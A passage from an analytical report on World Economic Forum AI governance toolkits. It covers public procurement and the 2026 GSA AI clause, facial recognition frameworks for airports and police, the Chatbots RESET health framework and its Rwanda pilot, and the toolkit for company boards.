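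A checklist can also give buyers a reason to demand documents, though the evidence for this is mixed because vendors often refused or sent very little. Buyers may do better to ask for something they can test themselves. In *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026) suggest a clause requiring that staff can override any AI recommendation and that the system records both the recommendation and the final decision. An official with no technical training could test this before accepting the system. The paper also argues that ethical principles rarely become explicit tender requirements, but it is conceptual and examined no tenders, so it can't show how often guidance like the Forum's is included in them.

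Rebecca's case is the clearest example of a demand for documents changing a purchase, even though the vendor never produced them. She could reject the purchase when the vendor refused because her city required the review and gave her the authority to do so. A buyer who follows the Forum's guidelines voluntarily may have no such requirement or authority.

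## Later procurement rules, and whether government buying sets standards for AI

The World Economic Forum hoped that its toolkit would also improve the AI that customers outside government buy. It argued in its 2020 guidelines that government purchasing often strongly influences markets, particularly young ones. On the page introducing the guidelines, it predicted that the new expectations about ethics and risk would "likely extend throughout other sectors".

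The argument has three premises:

1. Governments buy a great deal of AI.
2. Suppliers will change their products to win government contracts.
3. They will then sell the changed products to everyone else.

Suppose a state government will buy software for sorting job applications only if the software reports error rates separately for men and women. The supplier adds the report. Maintaining one product is cheaper than maintaining two, so a supermarket chain that buys the software a year later gets the report without asking for it.

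The Oxford Internet Institute made the same argument to a British parliamentary inquiry, saying that strategic procurement could have "positive spill-over effects in the industry" (quoted by Sanchez-Graells in *Some further thoughts on setting procurement up to fail*).

### Do governments buy enough?

The European Commission puts public procurement at over 15% of the EU's GDP, a figure that Sanchez-Graells quotes in a post published alongside *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement*. But that figure includes spending on roads and hospital meals, and many public bodies spend the money separately. An AI company cares about how much of its own revenue comes from governments with the same requirements.

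That share depends on the product. Prison services are almost the only customers for software that predicts reoffending, so they could demand a lot from suppliers, but hardly anyone else would benefit. A general-purpose chatbot has millions of private users who could benefit, but a single government is a small part of its market. The first and third premises therefore tend not to be true of the same product. Both are most likely to be true where public bodies are large customers among many, as with software for hospitals or recruitment.

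The argument is also weaker when governments build their own systems, because there is no supplier to influence. Sanchez-Graells told the parliamentary inquiry that in-house development was extremely rare. The Brazilian and American counts from 2020 suggest otherwise, at least for the simpler systems of that time.

### Do suppliers adapt?

A US proposal in 2026 was a good test of whether government buying sets standards for AI. In March, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared contracts for federal agencies, released a draft clause for AI purchases, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). A revised draft in June drew more than 75 comments, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Palantir, a data-analysis company, asked GSA to withdraw the rule and said it couldn't answer for models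 that other companies had made. The chipmaker Nvidia objected that the rule would exclude publishers of open models, who often have no dealings with the government and couldn't meet the rule's terms. Some companies warned that they might look for government business outside GSA's contracts.

GSA conceded several points in the final clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026. The clause applies to subcontractors only if they handle government data, and it caps what a supplier owes for decommissioning a system after a termination for cause at 25% of the order (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). GSA also removed most references to the "unbiased AI principles", a set of political neutrality rules from a 2025 executive order. Suppliers must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritise accuracy and objectivity.

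Civil liberties groups had also opposed the neutrality rules, and an analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology called the final text a significant improvement, as Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’*. The clause still has strong terms. Suppliers have seven days to report a material change that makes a model substantially more biased, less safe or less truthful. The government can run its own automated tests and stop using the model at any time. The clause also overrides conflicting terms in a supplier's standard contract, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). A big central buyer can evidently change what suppliers agree to, though it may have to bargain first.

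A supplier can also refuse a government buyer's terms. Early in 2026 the Defense Department reportedly told the AI company Anthropic to allow the use of its model for "all lawful purposes". The resulting dispute ended with an order for all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*.

The Forum's argument assumes that the buyer wants higher standards than the supplier, but in this case the buyer wanted fewer restrictions. A government can use its buying power to strengthen safeguards, weaken them, or push its political views. The legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that the government would push its views, because the GSA clause lets it test models for "unsolicited ideological content" without defining the phrase.

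### Does anyone else benefit?

A supplier can keep its government product separate, so changes made for government buyers may never reach the version other customers use. In 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Gov and Anthropic launched Claude Gov, both for American agencies.

Many government terms also protect only the government. Under M-25-22, the main federal memorandum on buying AI, agencies must stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public agency data without consent (Vought (2025), in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*). A supplier can comply and still train on data from other customers, such as a supermarket.

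The White House has also been pushing agencies to buy products that are already on the market. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing the Acquisition of Commercial Products and Services* (2026) asked agencies to report their recent contracts for non-commercial items. Buying off the shelf often saves money, but a government that does so is less likely to demand a product different from what other customers buy.

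Contract terms may spread more easily than product changes. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) advises private companies to copy GSA's approach to model changes, which gives the buyer notice, access to the new model and a chance to test it. But a single blog post is slight evidence. Zava also doesn't assume private buyers will have GSA's bargaining power.

### Sanchez-Graells's objection

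Sanchez-Graells calls the use of purchasing to control AI "regulation by contract". He argues that it needs clear obligations, effective ways to enforce them, and public officials who can write and monitor them. He doubts that AI purchases meet these conditions.

*Public Procurement, Digitalisation, and the Values Challenges* (2024) uses accuracy to show how hard it is to write a clear obligation. The buyer has to choose a measure, a minimum figure and the period it covers, and decide how many wrong results in a row are acceptable. These questions come up again as the system changes. The supplier usually knows more about them than the buyer, so it can end up proposing the test and then judging whether its own system passes.

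The problem is worse when a few suppliers dominate, because the buyer can't easily find another. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) makes a similar point about limited choice and dependence on one vendor, but adds that open-source AI has begun to give buyers more options.

Enforcement is difficult even when the contract is clear. Suppose a welfare agency finds that its system wrongly flags disabled claimants for fraud. A price reduction won't fix the system. Cancelling the contract may leave the agency with no way to process claims, and banning the supplier from future tenders comes too late for the people already flagged. Sanchez-Graells also expects some agencies to have little interest in strict enforcement.

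This is partly because purchasing officers normally work for the department that wants the system, but regulation by contract requires them to restrain that department as well as the supplier. Sanchez-Graells develops this point in *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In a review for Jotwell, the legal scholar Orla Lynskey notes that procurement law has most of its effect before a contract begins. Afterwards, the department and the supplier can settle many questions between themselves. For example, a welfare office might accept more errors in exchange for a shorter queue.

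In a University of Bristol announcement of his book on the subject, Sanchez-Graells therefore called it "fanciful" to hope that public buying power will restrain the largest technology companies. He proposes an independent authority that would set compulsory requirements and authorise AI systems before public bodies use them.

### The best reply

His objection is very strong against replacing regulation with contracts but weaker against using both, because some of the problems he describes mainly affect buyers who act alone. A small council can't design a good accuracy test, but a central agency can design one for hundreds of councils. A standard clause also saves each council from negotiating with a company that has far better lawyers. American local governments already share a template vendor agreement through the GovAI Coalition. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* lists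 it among several sets of terms for public buyers.

There is also good evidence from green building that public purchasing can change private markets. Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel (2014) studied Californian cities that required their own new buildings to meet LEED, a green building standard. Private developers in those cities became more likely to use the standard too, and local suppliers invested in the necessary expertise. This evidence supports the third premise better than anything yet published about the Forum's toolkit.

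But LEED has published criteria, and outside assessors certify the buildings. No comparable criteria or assessors exist for judging whether a benefits system is fair or its explanations are adequate. The Forum's argument is most plausible for specific contract terms that a buyer can check, such as advance notice of a new model. Sanchez-Graells is probably right that suppliers will end up deciding what words like "transparent" and "ethical" mean. An independent authority could help by writing tests of these qualities for buyers to put in their contracts.

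### What a public buyer meets in 2026

Governments and standards bodies have produced many more rules and model contracts since the Forum began its project. A citation, a shared author or copied text could link these documents to the toolkit. Similar advice is weak evidence of a link, since people who face the same problem often ask the same questions.

| Instrument | Legal force | Main duties or terms | Link to the Forum's toolkit |
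|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making (2019) | Compulsory for federal departments | Assess a system's impact before using it; publish the result; add safeguards as the impact rises | The Forum cited the directive and reprinted its impact levels |
| US memorandum M-25-22 (2025) | Binds most federal agencies, and suppliers only through contracts | Use a mixed team; identify high-impact uses; protect government data; avoid dependence on one vendor | None established |
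| US memorandum M-26-04 (2025) | The same, but expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it | Obtain documents on language models; include neutrality terms | None established |
| GSA's AI clause (2026) | Binds suppliers whose contracts include it | Protect government data; report violations and harmful changes; allow government tests | None established |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Law | Avoid banned uses; assess the effect of some high-risk systems on fundamental rights | None established |
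| EU model contract clauses (first proposed in 2023) | Voluntary until the parties sign them | Meet terms based on the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems | None established |
| Australia's model clauses | Voluntary until the parties sign them | Meet terms on AI that the government buys or that suppliers use in their work | None established |
| IEEE 3119-2025 | Voluntary technical standard | Follow a process from defining the problem to monitoring the contract | None established |

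Canada's directive is older than the toolkit, so the influence ran from Canada to the Forum. The Forum reprinted the directive's four levels, which range from brief, reversible effects to permanent ones. In Canada, a higher level brings stricter duties, and at the top two levels a person has to make the final decision. The directive covers the use of a system, so a department can't avoid it by building the system itself.

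The US memorandum M-25-22 replaced one from the Biden administration and applies to tenders issued from 30 September 2025. It doesn't cover national security systems or common commercial products with some AI built in, such as a word processor that corrects grammar. The second exception leaves out products through which government standards could have reached millions of private users. GSA's clause goes further by covering document tools if a language model is a material feature and handles government data.

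M-25-22's advice on mixed teams and avoiding dependence on a single vendor resembles the Forum's guidelines 7 and 10. But its sections on scope and agency duties rely on American statutes, executive orders and earlier memoranda, and don't cite the Forum.

M-26-04 supplements M-25-22 for language models. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Suppliers must provide documents on training, risks and test scores, and a way for users to report bad outputs, according to GovCIO's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. The toolkit calls for much of the same information, but M-26-04 takes its central principles from the executive order on political neutrality.

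The European Union's model clauses let public bodies put the AI Act's high-risk rules into contracts before the Act applies in full, as the Oregon State Bar's *EU Model Clauses for AI Procurement* explains. The clauses grew out of terms for buying algorithms that Amsterdam began developing in 2018, before the Forum published its first draft. Sanchez-Graells considers the EU clauses inadequate for buying AI.

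Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes the Australian clauses. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that writes technical standards, published IEEE 3119-2025. Gisele Waters and Cari Miller led the group that wrote it. They had already written purchasing guidance, which the European Business Review lists alongside the Forum's. They may well have known the Forum's toolkit, but their own guidance was another obvious source for the standard.

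The World Economic Forum also submitted its workbook to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has a copy on its website, but this does not show that NIST used it. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, covers purchased systems mainly through broad advice on managing risks from third parties, which is too general to trace to the workbook.

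### The move towards binding law

In its May 2025 report, the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a panel of independent experts, names the Forum among the organisations whose work it drew on and cites the 2020 guidelines in a footnote. But in another footnote it notes that the workbook refers to individual rights rather than human rights. The difference matters because states have duties under international human rights law regardless of their national laws or contracts.

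The report describes a recent shift from voluntary AI guidelines to binding law. Its main examples are the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty, the first binding international agreement on AI. Its list of binding standards includes some national examples that are much less binding, such as Rwanda's plans to write purchasing guidelines and a Chilean project that produced standard tender terms. Chile's terms are fairly specific, however, and include requests that suppliers provide statistical measures of fairness and analyses of bias.

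The binding rules also have large gaps. The AI Act lets police and migration authorities keep their use of high-risk systems out of the public database. The treaty covers public authorities and companies acting for them, but each country that joins can decide how far to apply its measures to other companies. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights recommends that states require human rights checks throughout a system's life, publicly register the AI they use, and ban uses such as mass surveillance and predictive policing.

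Governments will still need capable buyers under binding law, so the working group also recommends training public officials. Rwanda's national AI policy, for example, provides for training in public purchasing departments.

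## Facial recognition and health chatbots: frameworks tested by police forces and in Rwanda

The procurement toolkit applies to almost any AI system that a government might buy. The Forum also wrote frameworks for facial recognition and for chatbots that advise patients, two uses in which mistakes can do serious harm. Both frameworks went through its usual sequence of workshops, publication and pilots.

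### Faces instead of boarding passes

The facial recognition work began in April 2019 with what the Forum calls flow management, in which people use their faces instead of tickets or passes, for example to board a plane. The working group included the airport operator Groupe ADP and the railway SNCF, which were considering buying such systems, and Amazon, Microsoft and IDEMIA, which supplied the technology. French members of parliament, academics, civil society groups and AFNOR Certification also took part. The Forum's *A Framework for Responsible Limits on Facial Recognition* (2020) gave operators principles and a self-assessment questionnaire.

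Narita International Airport, which serves Tokyo, tested the questionnaire on One ID, a system from the Japanese company NEC. A kiosk records a passenger's face at check-in, and the passenger can then drop off bags, enter security and board without showing a passport or boarding pass. According to the World Economic Forum's *Responsible Limits on Facial Recognition* (2020), the self-assessment took six weeks, longer than planned, partly because so many departments had to contribute.

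Narita published its answers, but some of them don't address the question. The questionnaire asks about the make-up of the system's training data and how well it matches the passengers. Narita replied that it had tested the system with airlines and had asked vendors for their results in NIST's tests of facial recognition software. Those results are useful, but they don't describe the training data. Narita answered the questions on privacy, unfair bias and civil rights by saying each time that a committee of outsiders had evaluated the risk, but it didn't give the committee's conclusions.

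The airport had started planning One ID in 2016, so the questionnaire came too late to affect its choice of technology or supplier. The test led the Forum to revise its 11 principles and reduce them to ten.

### The certification plan

AFNOR Certification then designed an audit. It covers how an operator manages its system, much as the ISO 9000 standards cover quality management, and does not assess the algorithm. For example, the operator has to compare facial recognition with other solutions before choosing it, set the error rates it expects, and check them once the system is running.

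AFNOR had good reasons for this approach, because nobody had settled how accurate such a system should be or how to measure fairness in a way that an auditor could check. But an airport could probably earn a certificate even if its software failed to recognise some groups more often than others, as long as the airport had measured the gap, tried to reduce it and kept staff at the gate to help.

Operators would pay for the audit. Auditors would review documents, make an unannounced visit and return every year. The plan gives a certificate's validity as one year in one place and three years in another. Narita, the first organisation to test the questionnaire, saw less need for an external audit because it considered its own processes robust enough.

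The World Economic Forum (2020) announced a "tested toolkit and certification framework" that December, but Narita had tested only the questionnaire, and the audit and certificate still needed trials. The Forum's later report on police use, *A Policy Framework for Responsible Limits on Facial Recognition* (2022), dates the end of the airport work to the same month and names no certified operator. The Forum's reports therefore provide no evidence that certification ever happened at scale.

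### The police framework

In November 2020 the Forum turned to the use of facial recognition in police investigations, working with the Netherlands Police, the United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI) and Interpol, which helps police in 195 countries cooperate. The World Economic Forum's *Law Enforcement Agencies Develop Best Practices for Using Facial Recognition* (2021) announced the first version of the framework in October 2021, and a revised version followed in November 2022.

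A wider group of 64 people advised the four partners, though only ten organisations and experts commented on the draft principles. The discussions followed the Chatham House Rule, which forbids participants to reveal who said what, so outsiders can't tell who objected to which parts.

The revised framework has nine principles for police forces:

1. Respect human rights, accept outside oversight and treat every match only as a lead.
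2. Use facial recognition only where it is necessary and proportionate, and explain why the alternatives would not do.
3. Have a trained examiner interpret each result and a second expert review it.
4. Choose software that performs best in large independent tests.
5. Look for errors and bias before and during use, and publish the audits.
6. Search only images and databases that have a legal basis.
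7. Set quality standards for images and watch for manipulated ones.
8. Train everyone who uses the system, and their managers.
9. Tell the public which software the force uses, how often it searches and how people can complain.

Unlike the procurement toolkit, the police framework rules out some uses, such as inferring someone's ethnicity, emotions, religion or sexual orientation, or making predictions about people. It also rules out databases of faces collected from the internet without a legal basis.

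### A search from start to finish

If a cash machine's camera records a thief withdrawing money with a stolen card, detectives might want to compare the image with a database of arrest photographs. The World Economic Forum describes how the Netherlands Police would handle such a search, and its framework includes a questionnaire that other police forces can use to check their own procedures.

Dutch detectives work under a public prosecutor and obtain a warrant for the images if the law requires one. They then ask a separate team of facial examiners to run the search. The questionnaire asks what the law allows, whether the image and the database each have a legal basis, and what alternatives the force considered. It doesn't specify how serious the crime must be, because the framework leaves that to legislators.

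**The search.** An examiner first checks that the image is good enough. The software then converts the face into a mathematical template and lists the photographs that resemble it most. A strict setting may miss the thief, while a loose one produces too many candidates. If the database holds a million photographs and the software wrongly matches one in 100,000, the list will contain about ten innocent people, even if the thief has never been arrested. (These figures are only illustrative.)

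A human examiner, who shouldn't know the background to the case, compares the candidates by eye. If one is a possible match, two more experts examine the pair of images independently. If they disagree, the more cautious conclusion stands. If the first examiner finds no match, another expert repeats the whole search. The detectives receive at most a lead, and still need other evidence, such as phone records, that the person was at the cash machine.

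The force then rates itself as compliant or non-compliant. If it is non-compliant, it explains why and says how it will fix the problem or why it can't. For example, a force with only one examiner on duty at night might admit that detectives sometimes get results nobody else has reviewed, and decide to hold those results until morning. Forces should repeat the assessment before any new use, after an update to the core algorithm and after relevant policy changes.

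This could expose real gaps, but it is less strict than the Dutch procedure. A force can meet the third principle with either a blind check or an examination by a second expert, so it could comply even if the second expert already knew the first one's answer. The force also grades itself and is only advised to publish the result. One question is whether its use of facial recognition respects the International Bill of Human Rights, and few police forces are likely to answer no.

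### What the pilots tested

Six forces from five countries took part in the pilot in the first half of 2022: the Brazilian Federal Police, France's Central Directorate of the Judicial Police and its National Gendarmerie, the Netherlands Police, New Zealand Police and the Swedish Police Authority. All except the Brazilian force already had working facial recognition systems.

The forces had four months to complete the questionnaire and comment on the framework. The organisers asked them whether the framework was useful and complete, but did not ask whether they complied with it. The foreword's confident claim that the framework works in practice is therefore based on the forces' opinions of it rather than on evidence that it reduced mistaken identifications.

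The pilot showed that procedures and training differed greatly between forces, but all agreed that a trained expert should review every result. Many forces wanted to be more open with the public but didn't know how. They also needed more guidance on live facial recognition, which compares faces on camera with a watch list as people walk past. The World Economic Forum credits the pilot with improving the framework but doesn't list the revisions.

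The report records no change in any force's policy. Even if a force's practice later matched the framework, it would be hard to attribute that to the Forum. The Dutch police helped write the framework, which describes their existing procedure. New Zealand Police had commissioned its own independent review, published in 2021, and had already decided to hold off on live facial recognition.

### The case for a ban

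Some critics think this work should have started by asking whether to allow facial recognition at all. In June 2021 Access Now, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and many other groups called for a ban on facial recognition in public spaces where it enables mass or discriminatory surveillance. They argued that no safeguards could fully remove the threat. San Francisco, Oakland and Boston had already banned their own agencies from using the technology. The World Economic Forum acknowledges that the UN human rights office repeated calls for a moratorium on remote biometric recognition in public spaces, at least until authorities can show that it has no significant problems with accuracy or discrimination and meets strict privacy standards.

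More accurate software would solve only some of the problems with police facial recognition. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, an innocent black man, after software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. Careful human review might well have prevented the arrest. But people may stay away from a protest because the police can identify them correctly, and more accurate software makes that problem worse.

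Guidelines could also make a disputed practice look settled. Two of the framework's four partners use facial recognition, and the foreword encourages governments to adopt laws that support its responsible use. This does little to help legislators still deciding whether to allow the technology at all.

The authors respond that police can investigate crimes and protect rights at the same time. They point out that most searches happen after the event, live use is rarer than people believe, and a match is never more than a lead.

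This defends the cash machine search fairly well, which compares one suspect with an existing police database, but it is weaker for some of the framework's other examples. To find a museum thief, police build a temporary database of every visitor and member of staff on the security footage, and they could do the same with footage of a demonstration. The framework also permits live searches. In an emergency, commanders may authorise one themselves, inform the oversight body within 24 hours and act on matches that no expert has checked.

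### Chatbots RESET

The health chatbot project began in January 2020, shortly before the pandemic made such chatbots much more common. Mitsubishi Chemical Holdings supported it and lent a fellow to help lead it. RESET stands for five early ideas for governing chatbots: reveal, escalate, substitute, explain and track.

The World Economic Forum's *Chatbots RESET* (2020) contains ten principles: safety, efficacy, data protection, human agency, accountability, transparency, fairness, explainability, integrity and inclusiveness. It turns them into 75 actions for developers, healthcare providers and regulators. Each action is optional, suggested or required, depending on the chatbot's risk type, which runs from I (low) to IV (very high):

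| Patient's condition | Chatbot informs care | Chatbot guides care | Chatbot diagnoses or treats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not serious | I | I | II |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Critical | II | III | IV |

The chatbot framework is more practical than the procurement toolkit because it ties actions to risk levels, but some of its examples are doubtful. It lists information on medicine doses and drug interactions as type I, alongside office hours, although a wrong dose can kill. Its transparency principle also lets a chatbot conceal the limits of its performance if its "intended purpose" requires this, but the framework doesn't explain when that would be acceptable.

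### The trial in Rwanda

After four pilots in private healthcare, the Forum and its affiliated centre in Rwanda tried the framework in public healthcare. They tried it on a triage tool from Babyl, the Rwandan arm of the British company Babylon Health. Babyl let patients consult nurses and doctors by mobile phone, and had signed a ten-year agreement with the government in 2020.

The pilot applied three of the ten principles, safety, accountability and transparency, according to HTN's *Report on chatbot triage tool in Rwanda released* (2022). Babylon had adapted the tool to Rwanda's language, diseases and health system. Digital Health reported at the tool's launch that call-centre nurses used it to decide what to ask patients and where to send them. The tool was therefore more an aid for nurses than a chatbot that patients used alone, which probably made it safer but also made it a less demanding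 test of the framework.

The World Economic Forum's *Chatbots RESET Framework* (2022) presents the pilot as a series of questions and answers with the service provider. The answers can show how the provider says it handles risk, but not whether patients were safer. The pilot's report still concluded that the experience reinforced the framework's benefits.

The evidence on Babyl's service as a whole is better. *Babyl Paradox* (Vota, 2025) describes a study in which people trained to act as patients sought care for malaria and respiratory infections. Babyl's staff asked 60% to 100% more questions than clinic staff in consultations that were 30% shorter, and they ordered fewer unnecessary tests. But the study compared remote care with in-person visits, so it can't show whether the triage tool helped, let alone the framework.

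Babyl enrolled 2 million patients and reached 450 of Rwanda's 510 primary health facilities before it stopped in September 2023. *Digital Primary Health in Rwanda* (Humuza, 2026) attributes the closure partly to problems such as poor integration with health centres and patients' difficulty with the technology. However, the study's interviews ended in January 2023, months before the closure. The finances of Babyl's parent company, Babylon, are a more direct explanation. Babylon lost $221.4 million in 2022, and its collapse left Rwanda's health ministry trying to keep the service going, according to The EastAfrican's *UK firm Babylon's woes impact Rwandan healthcare* (2023). None of the framework's ten principles covers what happens to patients if the supplier fails.

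PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* describes a later trial in Rwanda in which a language model advises health workers during visits. There is no established link between that trial and the Forum's framework.

### The law in 2026

The EU AI Act now covers many of the same uses, and some of its rules are considerably stricter.

| Use | EU AI Act | Forum framework |
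|---|---|---|
| Live police identification in public | Bans it, with narrow exceptions | Permits it with independent approval, or a commander's approval in an emergency |
| Police search of recorded images | Treats it as high-risk and normally requires two people to verify a match | Recommends review by a second expert |
| Opt-in identity check to board a plane | Generally leaves it outside the high-risk category | Recommends consent, an alternative and certification |
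| Health chatbot | Requires disclosure that it is AI, and more if it is a high-risk medical device or sorts emergency patients | Recommends disclosure, and more actions as risk rises |

The ban on live identification has applied since February 2025. The exceptions cover searches for missing people and certain victims, imminent threats to life, terrorist attacks, and suspects in listed serious crimes. National law has to permit the use, and a judge or independent authority has to authorise it. In an emergency, the police can start without authorisation, but they must request it within 24 hours and, if they don't get it, stop and delete the data. Under the Forum's framework, the police only have to inform the oversight body and justify their decision.

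The Act's rules for searches of recorded images are looser. Police normally need authorisation within 48 hours to search for a particular suspect, but not to identify a potential suspect for the first time based on facts directly linked to the crime. The cash machine search would probably fall under that exception, though national law may still require a warrant. These high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

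Airports in the EU must also follow data protection law. AFNOR wrote its audit with that law in mind, but in 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators, concluded that airports should not keep passengers' face data in a central database under their own control. The Board said passengers should hold either the data or the only key to it.

The United States has mostly left states and cities to regulate police use of facial recognition, and lawsuits have also changed some rules. Williams sued Detroit over his arrest, and under a 2024 settlement the city's police may no longer arrest anyone based on a facial recognition match alone. A court can enforce this limit, which is much the same as the one the Forum's framework recommends.

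## The AI toolkit for boards of directors

The Forum launched *Empowering AI Leadership*, a toolkit for company directors, in January 2020. Its procurement and facial recognition documents are for people who buy or run AI systems, whereas directors usually only supervise the executives who do.

### What a board does, and why it may have to oversee AI

Shareholders elect a company's board of directors, and the board appoints the chief executive. The executives, or management, draw up the strategy and run the business day to day. The directors approve the biggest plans, check the results and can replace the chief executive. A board may meet only six or eight times a year, so it leaves much of the detailed work to committees, such as an audit committee for the accounts and a risk committee.

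The World Economic Forum's *Empowering AI Leadership* distinguishes the board's job from that of executives. At a bank, for example, executives choose the software that decides who gets a loan, and the board has to find out whether that software makes good loans and stays within the law. The toolkit argues that AI needs the board's attention because it affects strategy, financial reporting and ethics at once.

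Directors may also have a legal duty to oversee AI. The World Economic Forum cites the G20/OECD Principles of Corporate Governance, a non-binding international standard under which directors should act "on a fully informed basis, in good faith, with due diligence and care". The Forum takes this to mean that, for AI, directors should try to stay informed about management's plans, the expected benefits, the risks and any new laws. It adds that this is not legal advice.

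American courts can enforce a narrower duty. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the 1996 *Caremark* decision opened the way to holding directors personally liable for failing to oversee the company. Directors have to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious problems to their attention, and they can't knowingly ignore its warnings.

Claims that directors failed to oversee a company's risks rarely succeed, but in 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let one go ahead against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no food safety committee and no regular process for keeping itself informed about food safety, although contamination is the most obvious danger for a company that makes only ice cream. A faulty AI system could be just as dangerous to an online lender, but probably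 not to a brickmaker whose staff use a chatbot to draft emails.

### Who made the toolkit and what it contains

Firth-Butterfield told Fortune that boards were making decisions about AI "without any tools to do so" (Vanian, 2019, *World Economic Forum Wants to Help Companies Avoid the Pitfalls*). The Forum had announced the project at Davos that January. It worked on the toolkit for a year with more than 100 companies and technology experts, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Toolkit Helps Companies Protect Society and Their Business* (2020).

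Ana Rollán of the Spanish bank BBVA led the project. The other fellows came from Accenture, IBM, Saudi Aramco and the drinks company Suntory. The Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD), the law firm Latham & Watkins, Splunk and the consultancy Best Practice AI also helped create the toolkit.

The toolkit has a glossary and 13 modules:

- **Strategy:** brand, competition, customers, cybersecurity, operating model, people and culture, technology, and sustainable development
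- **Control:** audit, ethics, governance and risk
- **Supporting:** responsibility, which gathers the duties that several modules share

The launch release gives the number of modules as 12, probably because it leaves out the responsibility module. The PDF introduction refers to seven strategy modules but lists eight. The World Economic Forum corrected this error in the web version.

Each module describes its topic and the board's responsibilities, then provides oversight tools, suggested agendas and further reading. Directors can read only the modules that match their committee work, though the Forum strongly recommends the ethics module to everyone. The agenda advice is realistic about boardroom politics, recommending that whoever leads the first discussion speak to the other directors beforehand to find out who wants to move fast and who has doubts.

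The operations and risk modules each have three tools, which directors use in order. First, they rate their own knowledge as "more than sufficient", "sufficient" or "insufficient". Next, they ask management a list of questions. Finally, they look up what to do about any gaps they found.

This last tool leans heavily towards growth. In the World Economic Forum's *Operations Strategy* module, it covers nine situations. Three are about getting more information, and five are about getting more out of AI, for example by speeding up progress or increasing the benefits. Only one is about risk, and its suggestions are to consult legal experts, develop a governance framework, set up an ethics board and request regular reports. None of the nine entries suggests delaying a system or switching it off. This emphasis suited Accenture and IBM, which sell AI services to the kinds of companies whose boards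 would use the toolkit.

### Who decides: the governance module

The World Economic Forum's *Governance* module has a single tool, a worksheet that lists 37 activities in ten groups, from choosing vendors to lobbying on AI laws. The board completes it in four steps:

1. Cross out the activities that don't apply to the company and add any that are missing.
2. Decide whether the present arrangements for each activity work or whether someone else should take it over.
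3. Decide whether the company needs an AI ethics board and which board committee should oversee AI.
4. Give each body a role in each activity.

The worksheet has a letter for each of seven roles:

| Letter | Role | Hypothetical example: a new lending model |
|---|---|---|
| R | Recommends a course of action | Data science team |
| C | Gives non-binding advice | AI ethics board |
| D | Makes the decision | Chief risk officer |
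| A | Approves the decision | Board's risk committee |
| E | Carries it out | Lending department |
| I | Is informed | Branch managers |
| O | Reviews approved decisions | Full board |

This is a good way to find gaps. If nobody can agree on who decides when to retire an old model, the company can settle that before the model fails.

None of the worksheet's letters shows who is accountable if something goes wrong, although the module promises to help boards decide how to share accountability. The worksheet also has columns only for the ethics board and the board of directors, even though the instructions ask directors to assign roles to executives as well. A company should add a column for executives and name one accountable person for each activity. Otherwise, after a failure, the chief risk officer who made the decision and the committee that approved it could blame each other.

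The module leaves directors to match AI activities to committees. They decide which activities most need oversight, which committee has the expertise and whose existing work is closest. If several committees are suitable but have no good way to coordinate, one of them or the full board should take on AI alone. If no existing committee is suitable, the board can create a new one, set up a task force or change an existing committee's members.

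A bank's board using these questions would probably assign lending models to the risk committee and AI used in the accounts to the audit committee. Delegation does not relieve the other directors of responsibility. Under the World Economic Forum's *Cybersecurity* module, for example, the whole board keeps ultimate responsibility for cyber risk even if a committee does most of the work.

Some of the 37 activities are far too detailed for directors; one includes keeping a history of customers' conversations with chatbots. A board could sensibly leave most of the worksheet for management to fill in and spend its own time on the few activities that could seriously harm customers or the company.

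### Ethics codes and ethics boards

In its ethics module, the World Economic Forum argues that directors can't judge whether an AI project fits the company's values unless someone has written those values down. It says that existing codes are helpful, but that many are vague and companies differ, so each company has to develop its own. The module's five tools help the board draft principles, set goals for an AI ethics board, choose its members, assess the draft code and check that people follow it.

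The toolkit's most specific advice is to give whistleblowers, whether employees or outsiders, direct and confidential access to an independent director. An analyst who discovers that a lending system treats foreign applicants unfairly could then report it to that director rather than to the executive who wants to launch the system.

The two modules differ on whether a company needs an AI ethics board. The ethics module's suggested agenda largely assumes that there will be one and includes the question of who should set it up. The governance module leaves the need for one open. Under its guidance, if the company already has an ethics board, directors should consider whether it is independent of commercial interests and has enough time and knowledge to deal with AI. If there is none, they should consider which problems one would solve and why people in the company might object.

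Neither module sets a threshold, such as the number of people a system affects. The case for an ethics board is probably strongest when a company's AI makes important decisions about people and nobody there is free to object to a profitable product. Some companies also appoint a senior executive for AI ethics.

Independence is hard to achieve. The Forum lists the AI ethics board of Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, as an example. In the worksheet's terms, this board could only counsel. In 2022 most of its members voted against a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Axon's chief executive soon announced plans to develop such drones for use in schools. Nine members publicly resigned, and the company paused the project.

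### A worked example: a bank's lending system

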